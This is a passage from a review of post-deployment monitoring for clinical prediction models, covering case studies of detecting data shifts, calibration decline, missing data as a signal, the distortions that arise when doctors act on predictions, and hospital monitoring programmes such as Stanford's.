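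Small samples also limited detection. In a separate experiment, the researchers replaced part of a normal sample with X-rays of men. With samples of 500, the p-value never fell below 0.1, even when they replaced half the images. With samples of 4,000, it fell below 0.05 once they had replaced 40%. Trillium would need about a month to collect 4,000 usable X-rays, and a small hospital would need much longer.

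If half the patients were men initially, replacing 40% of the sample with men raises their share to 70%. By the formula in the section on outcome monitoring, counting the men recorded in patients' files would detect this change after about 56 patients. Testing the images makes sense only for changes that no recorded field captures.

The test also detected increases in some patient groups more easily than in others. It detected an extra 5% of patients aged 18 to 35, but detected extra patients aged 65 or over only when the increase reached 30%. One reason may be that the younger group made up only 6% of patients, so the extra 5% nearly doubled its share, whereas the extra 30% raised the older group's share only from 62% to 73%. But group size can't be the whole explanation, because extra outpatients (19% of patients) were harder to detect than extra inpatients (57%).

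### Was the Covid-19 alarm a hit or a false alarm?

The alarm was false under the first section's definition of a harmful shift, because measured performance had not dropped. Kore and colleagues count it as a success because they wanted to detect a change in the patients, and the patients had changed.

The flat AUROC is only weak evidence that the network was still safe to use. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, and an average over 14 findings may barely change when performance on one of them falls. When the researchers artificially changed the mix of hospital sites, the averaged measures changed by less than 3%, but the F1 scores of some individual findings changed more. Covid-19 wasn't one of the 14 findings. The language software that produced the labels may also have become less reliable as the reports changed.

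The alarm was not a useful warning, whether or not the shift was harmful. The researchers describe the changes in the X-rays as "obvious to human radiologists", and the hospital was already counting its Covid-19 patients every day.

Their best argument for monitoring inputs applies to hospitals that do have labels but check only a sample of cases. Suppose a hospital reviews 90 men and 10 women every month because that was the mix at launch, and the model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women. The review gives an error rate of 9.2%. If the mix reverses to 10% men and 90% women, the true error rate rises to 18.8%, but the review still gives 9.2%. Monitoring the inputs would reveal the new mix, so the hospital could change its sample.

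### Seven hospitals in the Toronto area

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested a similar detector on the records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medicine wards at seven hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. A neural network with 91 inputs predicted each day whether a patient would die in hospital within the next two weeks. After comparing several detectors on artificially damaged data, the researchers chose MMD applied to the network's predictions.

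They then looked for the effects of known events by comparing the patients before each event with the patients after it. For some events, they also moved a 14-day window forward one day at a time.

| Event | Result |
|---|---|
| Two hospitals introduce a more sensitive troponin test (for heart damage), February 2015 | No shift detected |
| One hospital does fewer BNP tests (for heart failure) | Shift detected |
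| The same hospital does fewer D-dimer tests (for blood clots) | Shift detected |
| Covid-19, all pandemic patients together | No shift detected |
| Covid-19, 14-day windows | Shift detected in April 2020 |

The two falls in testing date from about 2015 and about 2018, but the paper contradicts itself about which came first.

The detector may have been correct not to flag the troponin change. It monitors only the network's predictions, so the lack of an alarm suggests that the new test barely altered them. The two changes it did detect were in how often doctors ordered a test. As at Penn, a simple count of missing laboratory results might have revealed these changes, and would also have shown engineers which test to investigate.

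Subasri and colleagues report that performance fell in several groups of patients after these two changes. AUROC fell by 0.12 among patients with respiratory disease. It fell by 0.26 among patients with diseases of the nervous system after the change in BNP testing, and by 0.11 among cancer patients after the change in D-dimer testing. The margins of error, mostly between 0.03 and 0.06, reflect only the variation from training the network five times with different random starting values. They don't include the uncertainty from having few patients in a group. With so many groups, some would also show a large fall by chance.

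The April 2020 alarm coincided with the first wave and Ontario's lockdown, so it is probably genuine. As with the alarm at Trillium, staff already knew what had changed. The researchers searched from March 2019 to June 2020, a period with about 35 separate 14-day windows. At a 5% significance level, we would expect one or two of them to trigger an alarm by chance. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for ordinary months, so we can't tell how unusual the April alarm was.

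### Updating the model after an alarm

Subasri and colleagues also used alarms to decide when to retrain the network. In a simulation covering March 2019 to August 2020, they updated it on data from recent patients after each alarm, which worked better than updating at fixed intervals. The best version used the previous 60 days of data, tested 1,000 hospital stays at a time, and required a p-value below 0.01 for an alarm. Training for too long on recent patients made the network worse, partly because it lost what it had learned from earlier patients.

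The reported benefit is hard to believe. During the pandemic, the updated network's AUROC was reportedly 0.44 higher than an unchanged network's. Since AUROC can't exceed 1, the unchanged network would have scored 0.56 or less, hardly better than chance. Yet the same paper reports AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.87 for the main groups of diagnoses, and no overall shift during the pandemic. A misplaced decimal point would explain the figure, but that is only a guess.

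The direction of the result is more plausible than its size, but the comparison is probably biased in favour of alarms. The researchers tried many settings for the size of the update, the alarm limit and the amount of training, and they seem to have picked the best ones using the same 18 months of data from which they report the gain. A hospital would have to choose its settings before it had the data.

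Updating the model also requires outcome labels, which here arrive at least two weeks after the prediction. If a hospital retrains as soon as the alarm sounds, most of the labelled patients will be from before the change. So an early alarm is more useful as a reason to withhold or discount the predictions than as a reason to retrain.

### Why the two Ontario studies differ

Both teams included patients from Trillium's hospitals and applied MMD to data from the first wave of the pandemic. Kore and colleagues found a clear shift but no loss of AUROC. Across the pandemic as a whole, Subasri and colleagues found no shift, yet updating the model brought a very large benefit.

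The difference in detection is easier to explain. Covid-19 directly changes how the lungs look on a chest X-ray, whereas a model based on blood tests and other hospital records may give a Covid-19 patient much the same risk as a patient with another serious infection. The length of the comparison period also matters. Ontario's first wave had subsided by the summer of 2020, so combining all pandemic patients up to August dilutes the difference visible in April.

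The studies don't establish how much harm the shift did. They used different models, outcomes and measures, and the only evidence of severe harm is the implausible gain of 0.44. The detectors' results don't establish this either, because MMD tests for change, not harm.

### Four deployed systems whose calibration declined

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four systems for 18 to 24 months each after doctors had started using them. All four belonged to one large healthcare organisation, and nobody altered the models or their thresholds during the study. System A predicted transfers to intensive care, B predicted sepsis, C supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and D used scans to predict adverse outcomes within 30 days. The study doesn't name the products, so other researchers can't check the results against what they know about those products.

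Each cell in the table gives the value at validation, in the first six months of use, and after that.

| System | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.02, −0.18, −0.36 |
| B | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.01, −0.21, −0.41 |
| C | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | −0.01, −0.09, −0.17 |
| D | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.00, −0.08, −0.19 |

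Kopanitsa concludes that calibration deteriorates before AUROC. We can check this by using the confidence intervals to divide each change by its standard error. In the first six months, System A's AUROC fell by about 1.1 standard errors, its calibration slope by 3.5 and its calibration intercept by 5.8. System B shows the same pattern, and System C shows it more weakly.

System D is an exception. Its AUROC fell by about 2.1 standard errors in the first six months and its slope by 1.7, so neither clearly moved first. Between the early and later periods, AUROC fell by another 2.8 standard errors and the slope by only 1.2. A hospital that monitored only the slope would have noticed this decline late. Only the intercept moved by at least two standard errors in all four systems during the first six months, which favours the simple comparison of observed and expected outcomes over the slope.

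Part of the early decline may come from incomplete data rather than drift. Developers usually validate a model on complete historical records, while a live system has only the data that has arrived by the time it makes a prediction. That difference exists from the first day, so it can't explain why all four systems continued to decline after six months.

### Missing and late data as an early signal

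Each system also generated *operational telemetry*, signals about the data supply such as how many inputs were missing and how late they arrived. Kopanitsa measured how closely the calibration slope moved with these signals over time. In the table below, −0.42 means that the slope tended to be 0.42 standard deviations lower when missing inputs were one standard deviation higher.

| Signal | A | B | C | D |
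|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Late data | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| Change in which inputs were available | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Change in frequency of the outcome | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Change in patient demographics | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Usual label delay | 1 to 3 days | 3 to 14 days | 2 to 8 weeks | 7 to 30 days |

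In every system, missing and late data tracked the decline more closely than demographics did. In Systems A and B, the inputs most often missing were recent vital signs, pending laboratory results, and forms that staff had not yet completed. Losing these could plausibly harm a model that predicts sudden deterioration.

The associations don't prove that missing data caused the decline, because two quantities that both change steadily over two years will be correlated even if they are unrelated. When Kopanitsa adjusted for time in an analysis of all the systems together, telemetry still explained more of the variation than demographics. But the paper reports a margin of error of about 0.14 for a coefficient of −0.42, which looks too small. With 24 monthly values and one predictor, the margin would normally be about 0.4. Shorter time intervals might account for some of the difference.

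The evidence that telemetry gives an early signal is weaker. Kopanitsa tested whether telemetry from one or two intervals earlier was associated with later performance, and reports that this temporal order held when any one system was left out. But elsewhere the paper describes the signals as preceding calibration loss or changing alongside it. It gives no lead time in days or weeks, and no false-alarm rate because it sets no alarm limit.

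Missing inputs were most informative for the two systems that least needed an early signal. One of them, System A, made more than 50,000 predictions a month and received its labels within three days, so a chart of outcomes could have shown the problem almost as soon as it became serious. In System C, where labels took up to eight weeks, the association with late data was too weak to distinguish from zero.

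A chart of the average predicted risk might have worked as well as telemetry. In System A, the outcome rate stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%. If the intercept has its usual meaning, a value of −0.36 implies the average prediction had risen from about 9% to roughly 12%. Detecting that rise takes only about 800 independent predictions and no labels. Kopanitsa recommends monitoring the distribution of scores but reports no results for it.

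### What live monitoring found

Records from a Swiss hospital give more direct evidence that stale data can mislead a model. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, recorded every prediction of BEACON, a system that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care at Bern. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, BEACON's average predicted risk was 0.18 when the latest lactate result was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A patient's score could therefore fall, and reassure doctors, only because the blood test was older.

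BEACON's developers had tested for this weakness before deployment and found only a minor effect, but their test excluded times when lactate or blood pressure readings were missing, which is when the problem is worst. Bedside staff couldn't see the pattern either. A retrospective analysis, rather than an automatic alarm, found it using a log that records the age of each input.

Doctors at Bern noticed another problem before anyone found it in the data. They complained of frequent alarms just after patients arrived, and the log then showed that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour. The data helped staff choose a remedy, which was to stop sending those alarms to doctors.

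The Bern team also ran a CUSUM chart of the difference in AUROC between men and women. It briefly crossed its threshold of 0.225, reaching 0.231. Noori and colleagues think small numbers caused the signal. Only 64 of the 212 patients were women, or about ten for each 18-day period on the chart.

The clearest success of a live input monitor comes from Clalit Health Services in Israel, which uses a model with 48 inputs to predict which patients will need hospital treatment in the next year. One input is the latest result for lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme measured in blood. The laboratories changed to a new testing kit in March 2023. In mid-2023 the monitor detected a shift in the values, which investigators traced to the kit.

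The change was gradual because many patients' latest result still came from the old kit. In a later simulation, predicted risk eighteen months after the switch would have been wrong by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than one point for about 1%. The alarm therefore came before most of the error, and long before one-year outcomes could have revealed it. But the error was small for nearly everyone, and the people who ordered the new kit knew about the switch from the start. A message from the laboratory would have given warning a few months before the alarm did. Noori and colleagues don't report how many other alarms Clalit had to investigate.

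Staff also know in advance when diagnosis codes will change. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* links shifts in the unlabelled records of MIMIC-IV, a large public hospital database, to changes in model performance. A major shift came with the move to the tenth edition of the international disease codes. The analysis was retrospective and leaves live detection to future work.

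Noori and colleagues also logged predictions from a model at Mount Sinai in New York that predicted which patients would miss their appointments. The model predicted that patients would miss 31.7% of evening appointments, but they missed 58.5%. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of the 2.9 million predictions, so the error had almost no effect on the overall figures. The hospital knew the outcome of each appointment the same day, so it could have found the error without a special detector by comparing predictions with outcomes separately for each time of day.

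### Simulated shifts in retinal images

Researchers can measure detection rates properly when they create the shifts themselves. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, used 130,486 retinal images from California and a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. They simulated each shift by replacing the ordinary mix of patients with a single group. Their best detector was a domain classifier trained on old and new images. They tested it on 500 more of each, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

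The table compares detection with the model's performance in each group. Among all patients, the model had a sensitivity of 66% and a specificity (the share of patients with mild or no disease whom it correctly cleared) of 98%.

| New images come only from | Training images needed from each period | Detection rate | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patients | 100 | 100% | 54% | 99% |
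| Patients with other eye diseases | 500 | 100% | 82% | 96% |
| Images of merely adequate quality | 500 | 100% | 66% | 97% |
| Latin American patients | 2,000 | nearly 100% | 66% | 98% |
| Women | 30,000 | 79% | 66% | 98% |

The detector was slowest to find the shifts toward Latin American patients and toward women, neither of which did harm. Latin Americans already made up 70% of the patients, and the model performed the same for women as for patients overall. The detector easily found the shift toward white patients, which was harmful because the model would miss many more cases of disease. But how easily a shift is detected is a poor guide to whether the model gets better or worse. When patients had other eye diseases, the model found more of those who needed referral but also produced more false positives.

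Koch and colleagues conclude that effective tools for detecting shifts exist, which seems to conflict with the weak results from Ontario. The results differ mainly because Koch and colleagues tested larger shifts. They went from a mixed population to a single group, which rarely happens in a clinic, whereas Kore and colleagues replaced at most half of their sample. The detectors also differed, and in the retinal study the domain classifier clearly outperformed a version of MMD. Both teams needed thousands of images to detect a change in patients' sex, though the clinics had recorded each patient's sex anyway.

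*AEGIS*, which describes software for overseeing medical AI after approval, reports a similar success with records from two hospitals. KS tests on 34 inputs produced no false alarms in 100 batches from the first hospital and flagged every batch of 500 or more patients from the second. With only 100 batches, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. Random sampling also hid any seasonal changes at the first hospital, and a difference between two hospitals may be much larger than a change within one.

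### An NHS trial with no known failure to find

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested whether British hospitals could run such monitoring on commercial products. They installed the software at two NHS trusts and ran old chest X-rays through two products, using 898 images at one trust and 564 at the other. Results appeared on a dashboard within about 20 seconds, and the images never left the hospital. Several of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the software.

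The study shows that the software runs, but not whether its alarms would be right. The researchers had no known failure to look for and didn't measure the products' accuracy. Their image monitor flagged 78 of the 898 X-rays as unusual, and most of these had a genuine problem such as poor positioning. But because they had set the limit so that slightly fewer than 10% of images would exceed it, the monitor would have flagged about this many in any collection of this size. They don't report how common the same problems were among the other 820 images.

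Luis and colleagues also used risk-adjusted CUSUM charts to track how often each product reported each finding, allowing for patients' age and sex. Each finding had one chart for increases and one for decreases, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Four charts raised an alarm, three for one product and one for the other. If the two products together reported 40 findings, chance alone would produce about four alarms. The researchers acknowledge that they did not correct for the number of charts.

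Another part of the study tracked how often doctors and radiographers accepted the products' results. Agreement stayed level at one trust and rose at the other from about 70% to just over 80% over ten sessions. Without the true diagnoses, it is impossible to tell whether the readers had begun to accept results too readily or had learned that the products were usually right.

The trial's monitoring platform deleted raw data after 30 days. The researchers had not extracted the second trust's data by then, so they lost its results for images and predictions. A hospital investigating a slow failure would need monitoring records going back years.

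### How much earlier than the staff?

*KAISEN* (2026), a benchmark for auditing clinical risk models, comes closest to measuring what a hospital needs to know, because it inserts a change at a known time and records detections, delays and false alarms at three alarm limits. At the middle limit, the monitor detected the change in 40 of 48 runs. All 27 false alarms came from five runs that shared a random seed, the number that sets the software's random choices. Most of the missed changes came from runs with another seed. Because the results depend so much on the seed, a hospital can learn little from them about how its own monitor would perform.

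The average delays in *KAISEN* leave out runs in which the monitor never detected the change, so a stricter limit can look faster than it is by missing the slowest cases. The benchmark recommends no standard limit, but advises each hospital to choose an acceptable false-alarm rate first and then set the limit using its own data from normal periods.

None of these studies measures how much earlier than staff a monitor would have detected a failure, at a fixed rate of false alarms. Simulations have no staff to compare a monitor with. In Ontario everyone knew about Covid-19, at Bern the doctors complained before anyone analysed the log, and at Clalit the laboratory knew about the new kit.

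Koch and colleagues recommend testing detectors on past shifts that a deployed system encountered. To measure lead time with such a test, researchers would have to set the alarm limit using earlier, ordinary months, including at least one winter. They would then replay the data in the order it arrived and compare the date of the first alarm with the date of the first complaint, help-desk report or notice from the laboratory. To count false alarms, they would also have to include models that never failed. Researchers would have to fix the false-alarm rate in advance, because a monitor that raises an alarm every week will always have raised one before the staff notice a problem. Singh points out that engineers soon ignore such a monitor or switch it off.

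## What do outcomes still show when people act on the predictions?

Hospitals deploy risk models so that doctors can prevent what the models predict. When doctors succeed, the outcomes no longer show whether the predictions were right. None of the checks against outcomes described so far, including replaying old data through a monitor, accounts for this.

### When success looks like failure

Suppose the death model flags 100 patients at 40% risk and is correct, so that 40 of them would die without extra care. A senior doctor visits each one, and the resulting treatment prevents half the deaths. The hospital counts 20 deaths instead of the expected 40, a gap of four standard deviations. On a chart of observed and expected deaths, the model seems to predict twice the true risk.

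The table extends this to the 400 patients from the first section, assuming doctors act only on group D, the patients scored at 40%.

| | Nobody acts on the scores | Treatment prevents half the deaths in group D | Untreated risk in group D rises to 60%, but treatment prevents a third of the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in group D | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Deaths in all four groups | 74 | 54 | 74 |
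| Observed ÷ expected deaths | 1.0 | 0.73 | 1.0 |
| Precision | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Sensitivity | 54% | 37% | 54% |
| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Is 40% the right untreated risk? | yes | yes | no |

In the middle column, every measure has become worse even though the model is as good as ever. A more effective treatment would make the model look even worse. If doctors prevented three quarters of the deaths in group D, for example, AUROC would fall to 0.59. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) points out that a more effective system will appear to degrade faster.

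Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated how acting on predictions distorts measured performance, using a model whose true performance never changed. When the chance of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the observed sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and precision by about 65%. Negative predictive value stays accurate if the model influences care only through its alerts, because unflagged patients then have the same care and outcomes as they would without the model. But it doesn't measure whether the alerts are correct.

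Recalibration would be the wrong response here. It would lower the 40% scores to 20%, so doctors who act only above 30% would stop visiting these patients, and forty of them would die.

The last column shows a real failure that the chart misses. A more dangerous infection has raised the untreated risk to 60%, but doctors have also started treating flagged patients earlier, so 40 die, as predicted. A doctor who leaves a patient untreated because the model predicts a 40% risk is now exposing that patient to a 60% risk.

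Calibration can even improve because staff have stopped responding to alerts. In the first example, deaths would go back up from 20 to 40 and the model would look perfect again. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that if a model is well calibrated both before deployment and while doctors use it, its use has not changed the outcomes. The proof assumes that nothing else has changed, which is not true in the last column.

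They also describe a model whose AUROC rises because its use harms patients. A cancer centre wants to give less radiotherapy to dying patients, so it treats only those whom the model expects to live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. Suppose 60 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without treatment, while 40 of 100 with fast-growing tumours survive with it and 20 without it. Under the new policy, 20 more patients die within six months, and the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71.

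### Outcomes that nobody looked for

A hospital records nearly every death on its wards, but it finds many diseases only if someone orders a test. When the model influences who gets the test, the hospital learns the outcome mainly for people the model flagged, a problem called *selective labels*. Statisticians have studied this problem in diagnostic tests since the 1980s as *verification bias*.

The model from the section on input monitoring flags 80 of the 100 people with a disease among 1,000 patients, along with 90 healthy ones. If doctors test everyone it flags and a tenth of the rest, they find the 80 flagged cases and 2 of the 20 missed ones. Recorded sensitivity is then 80/82, or 98%, although true sensitivity is 80%. If the model deteriorates and flags only 50 of the 100, doctors find those 50 and 5 of the 50 it missed. Recorded sensitivity falls only to 91%, even though true sensitivity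 has dropped to 50%. The disease also seems rarer, because the hospital now knows of 55 cases instead of 82.

Precision is more reliable here because doctors tested every flagged patient. It falls from 47% to 36%, although a real decline in the disease could cause the same drop. To measure sensitivity, the hospital could test a random tenth of the unflagged patients and count each case it finds ten times. The 2 cases found would then count as 20, which gives the correct sensitivity of 80%. This would require about 80 tests on people with no apparent need for one. The tests doctors ordinarily order can't replace the random sample, because doctors test the patients who look ill.

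Radiologists may also come to accept a product's results more often, as may have happened in the NHS trial. Their reports are then no longer independent of the product, which makes them a poor standard for checking it.

### Predictions made after the doctor already knows

Doctors' actions can affect a model's inputs as well as the outcomes it predicts. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examines the Epic Sepsis Model in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020. Sepsis developed in 4.9% of the stays. The researchers took the patient's highest score up to a cutoff time and varied the cutoff.

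| Scores counted | AUROC | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before doctors ordered any relevant test or treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The relevant orders were for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures and lactate tests. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. The last row is the earlier result that the model did no better than chance at this stage. Its precision was about what a hospital would get by flagging patients at random.

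One likely reason is that the model uses antibiotic orders as an input, so a high score may partly reflect a doctor's suspicion. But early prediction is also harder. The AUROC of a simple comparison model that used no orders fell from 0.60 to 0.51, so more than half of Epic's fall from 0.62 may be unrelated to doctors' orders. The scoring method may also contribute, because half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours of admission, whereas many other patients stayed for days and had more chances to reach a high score. This might explain why Epic's AUROC fell slightly below 0.5.

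A monitor that uses scores from the whole stay could therefore show an AUROC of 0.87 every month while the alerts give doctors almost no new information. If doctors started ordering blood cultures sooner, the AUROC for scores from before patients met the sepsis criteria might even rise, though the model had not improved. The University of Michigan quotes Donna Tjandra, one of the researchers, as saying that evaluators need to consider when in the clinical workflow they test a model.

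For sepsis, a monitor should score only the predictions made before a doctor's first relevant order, which requires accurate records of order times. This cutoff is approximate, because a doctor may suspect sepsis before ordering anything or order a lactate test for another reason. The formal onset of sepsis is too late a cutoff. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7 hours before the patient met a standard definition of sepsis.

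### Retraining on outcomes the model has changed

Retraining a model that only appears to be failing can make it actually fail. In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this with 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They trained a model to predict death, then changed the outcomes of some correctly flagged patients from death to survival, as if doctors had saved them, and retrained the model on the altered records. They always set the threshold to catch 90% of deaths, so any decline in performance appeared as lower specificity, meaning that more survivors were wrongly flagged.

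After one retraining, the model had lost 9% to 39% of its specificity. The study's preprint, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), reports that in the Boston data, specificity after one retraining was 0.27 when doctors saved only 5% of the correctly flagged patients. A model trained on unaltered outcomes had a specificity of 0.44. The retrained model would therefore raise 730 false alarms per 1,000 survivors instead of 560. Its AUROC was 0.74 instead of 0.82. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, because the records showed dangerous signs followed by survival.

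These losses are surprisingly large for so few altered outcomes, and prevented deaths may not be the only cause. To represent neglect, the simulation also changed up to 1% of the patients correctly classed as low-risk from survivors to deaths. If a tenth of patients die, this adds nearly as many altered outcomes as saving 5% of the flagged patients does. These added deaths reduce specificity especially sharply because catching them requires a lower threshold. The averages over all rounds of retraining fit this explanation, since specificity fell from 0.60 with no alterations to 0.48 when doctors saved 5% of flagged patients, but only to 0.41 when they saved 50%.

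One model can also affect another. In another simulation, a model that predicts kidney injury helped doctors prevent some deaths from that injury. A new model for predicting death, trained on the resulting records, had 8% to 15% lower specificity.

Neither of the two remedies Vaid and colleagues tried fully restored performance. Adding an input that marked which patients had received care because of a prediction made the model rely too heavily on that input. Leaving those patients out of the training data removed many of the people most likely to die. Both remedies require hospitals to record when staff act on a prediction, which the researchers recommend they start doing immediately.

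### Monitoring only untreated patients

Jean Feng, a biostatistician at the University of California, San Francisco, and several groups of colleagues have designed ways to monitor a model despite these effects. Most of their methods are meant to estimate what would have happened without the extra treatment.

The simplest is to ignore everyone who received it. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that this gives misleading values for AUROC and overall accuracy, because untreated patients are mostly low-risk. Tracking calibration at each level of predicted risk can still work if one of two conditions holds:

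- Among patients with the same score, and the same values of any other recorded factors the analyst includes, the choice to treat is unrelated to how the patient would have done without treatment.
- Doctors do favour some patients for reasons nobody recorded, but the resulting bias stays constant.

For example, among patients with a 40% score, doctors might treat those who look sickest, so that 30% of the untreated ones die. If that rate later rises to 45%, the 15-point rise indicates a real change, provided the 10-point gap between untreated patients and the whole group has stayed the same. But the gap may change if doctors start to distrust the model and rely more on their own judgment about whom to treat. In a simulation where such a shift in treatment coincided with a real change and partly hid it, the monitor's power to detect the problem dropped by 30%.

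The design withholds nothing from anyone, but it provides little information about the patients who matter most. Detecting a rise from 40% to 55% takes about 96 untreated patients, by the formula from the section on outcome monitoring. If doctors treat 95 of every 100 patients with that score, the hospital needs about 1,900 patients with that score to find 96 who are untreated. Feng and colleagues also found that detection took much longer when doctors trusted the model too much and the change was concentrated among high-risk patients.

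### Weighting by the chance of treatment

*Inverse probability weighting* gives more weight to untreated patients of a kind that doctors usually treat. Suppose that half of 100 flagged patients are frail and would die at a rate of 60% without treatment, while the rest would die at a rate of 20%. The true average is 40%. Doctors treat 80% of the frail patients and 20% of the others:

| | Untreated | Deaths among them | Weight | Weighted deaths |
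|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | 10 | 6 | 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 | 30 |
| Not frail | 40 | 8 | 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 | 10 |
| Total | 50 | 14 | | 40 |

The raw death rate among the untreated is 28%, but the weighted figure is the correct 40 in 100.

The method assumes that the hospital has recorded every factor that affects both the choice to treat and the outcome, which no one can verify from the data. It also assumes that every kind of patient has some chance of going untreated. If doctors treated 49 of the 50 frail patients, the remaining patient would have a weight of 50, and whether that patient died would change the estimate by 50 percentage points. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues note in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (2023) that this problem is more likely with an accurate model. Monitoring also can't begin until the hospital has studied doctors'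 treatment habits after deployment, so patients are exposed to an unmonitored model until then.

Randomising the treatment would make the weights known exactly. In that paper's example, a model predicts readmission and the treatment is a follow-up appointment within five days. Randomising some of those appointments might be acceptable, but randomising antibiotics for suspected sepsis would not. In simulations, randomisation sped up the detection of changes in risk among patients with a follow-up appointment. It delayed detection among patients without one, because it put fewer patients in that group.

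Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many outcomes the model prevented and add them back. In the opening example, a reliable estimate that treatment halves the risk would turn the 20 observed deaths back into 40. Unlike the alarms from Feng's designs, this method gives the size of any change in performance. But if treatment really prevents only a quarter of deaths, the untreated total is 27, and the correction would hide the fact that the model overpredicts by half.

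### Withholding predictions from a random few

Statistically, the best solution is a *hold-out set*, a random group of patients whose doctors don't see the prediction. These doctors can still treat as they see fit, so their patients' outcomes show the risk under ordinary care. This method requires no assumptions about doctors' motives.

The more useful the model is, the more harm it does to withhold its alerts. If alerts lower the risk of death from 40% to 20%, withholding them from the 96 patients needed above would lead to about 19 more deaths. Holding out a smaller share of patients doesn't avoid this, because the same number is still needed and takes longer to collect. Withholding 5% of predictions at a hospital with 200 admissions a week gives ten patients a week, so detecting a rise in average risk from 10% to 13% would take 90 weeks.

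*Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) defends withholding scores from some patients, arguing that everyone may otherwise eventually receive worse predictions. It also argues that patients who had a score but went untreated are not an adequate substitute for a hold-out set. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) is more cautious, arguing that more accurate scores for other patients may not justify withholding them from some, particularly without informed consent, and that the risk of harm must be acceptable. But where hospitals don't record how staff respond to scores, a hold-out set may be the only workable way to update the model. Ansari and colleagues add that the objection to withholding scores becomes stronger once doctors rely on the model as part of standard care.

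### Monitoring a different quantity

In the remaining design, the model predicts two risks for each patient, one with treatment and one without, and the monitor compares the outcome with the risk for the option the patient received. If the model predicts a 40% risk of death without treatment and 20% with it, 20 deaths among 100 treated patients match its prediction. Feng and colleagues' monitor raises an alarm when predictions for any of several chosen groups of patients become overconfident, meaning more extreme than the true risk by more than a set tolerance.

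This design needs no weights, no preliminary study and no withheld predictions. In simulations of twelve kinds of change, it was consistently the most powerful of the designs that accounted for treatment. A monitor that ignored treatment was sometimes the fastest and sometimes among the slowest.

The ethical difficulty is smaller, but the design still assumes that the hospital has recorded every important reason for treating a patient. It is also sensitive to small errors that were present from the start, and an alarm may concern only a small group of patients. The main practical problem is that most existing models give each patient only one risk, rather than one with treatment and one without. Adding treatment as an input is not enough, because doctors treat the sickest patients, so a model trained on ordinary records may learn that treatment raises the risk of death.

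## What do hospitals and regulators monitor, and what follows an alarm?

Few hospitals run anything as elaborate as Feng's designs. A hospital has to watch many models with a small staff, and most everyday checks are simple. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the better documented programmes, at Stanford Health Care in California. The programme's monitoring plans state what staff will measure, when they will review it, who has to respond and what that person should do.

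### Stanford's working programme

The plans cover system integrity, performance and impact. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a software vendor's summary of the paper, lists the measures and the people responsible:

| | Question | Typical measures | Who responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| System integrity | Does the software run and receive its data? | errors, delays, outages | data engineers |
| Performance | Are the outputs correct? | AUROC, precision, drift, agreement with human labels | data scientists and informaticists |
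| Impact | Do staff act on the outputs, and does it help? | use, follow-up rates, staff feedback | business analysts and the tool's owner |

According to OwnYourAI, 12 deployed systems have such plans, with monthly, quarterly or yearly reviews. A quarterly review is frequent enough for a failure like EuroSCORE's. But Michigan paused its sepsis alerts within a month of its first Covid-19 patient, so a hospital also needs automatic alerts between reviews to catch sudden failures.

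The summary also mentions an acceptance band of 75% to 125% for decisions about retraining or retirement. If Penn had applied this relative band to the share of deaths flagged in advance, the fall from 58.8% to 42.3% would have crossed the lower limit, because it left only 72% of the original value. The band would be far too lenient for AUROC, since guessing scores 0.5. The Epic Sepsis Model's result of 0.63 at Michigan would fall within the band even when compared with 0.83, the highest figure Epic reported.

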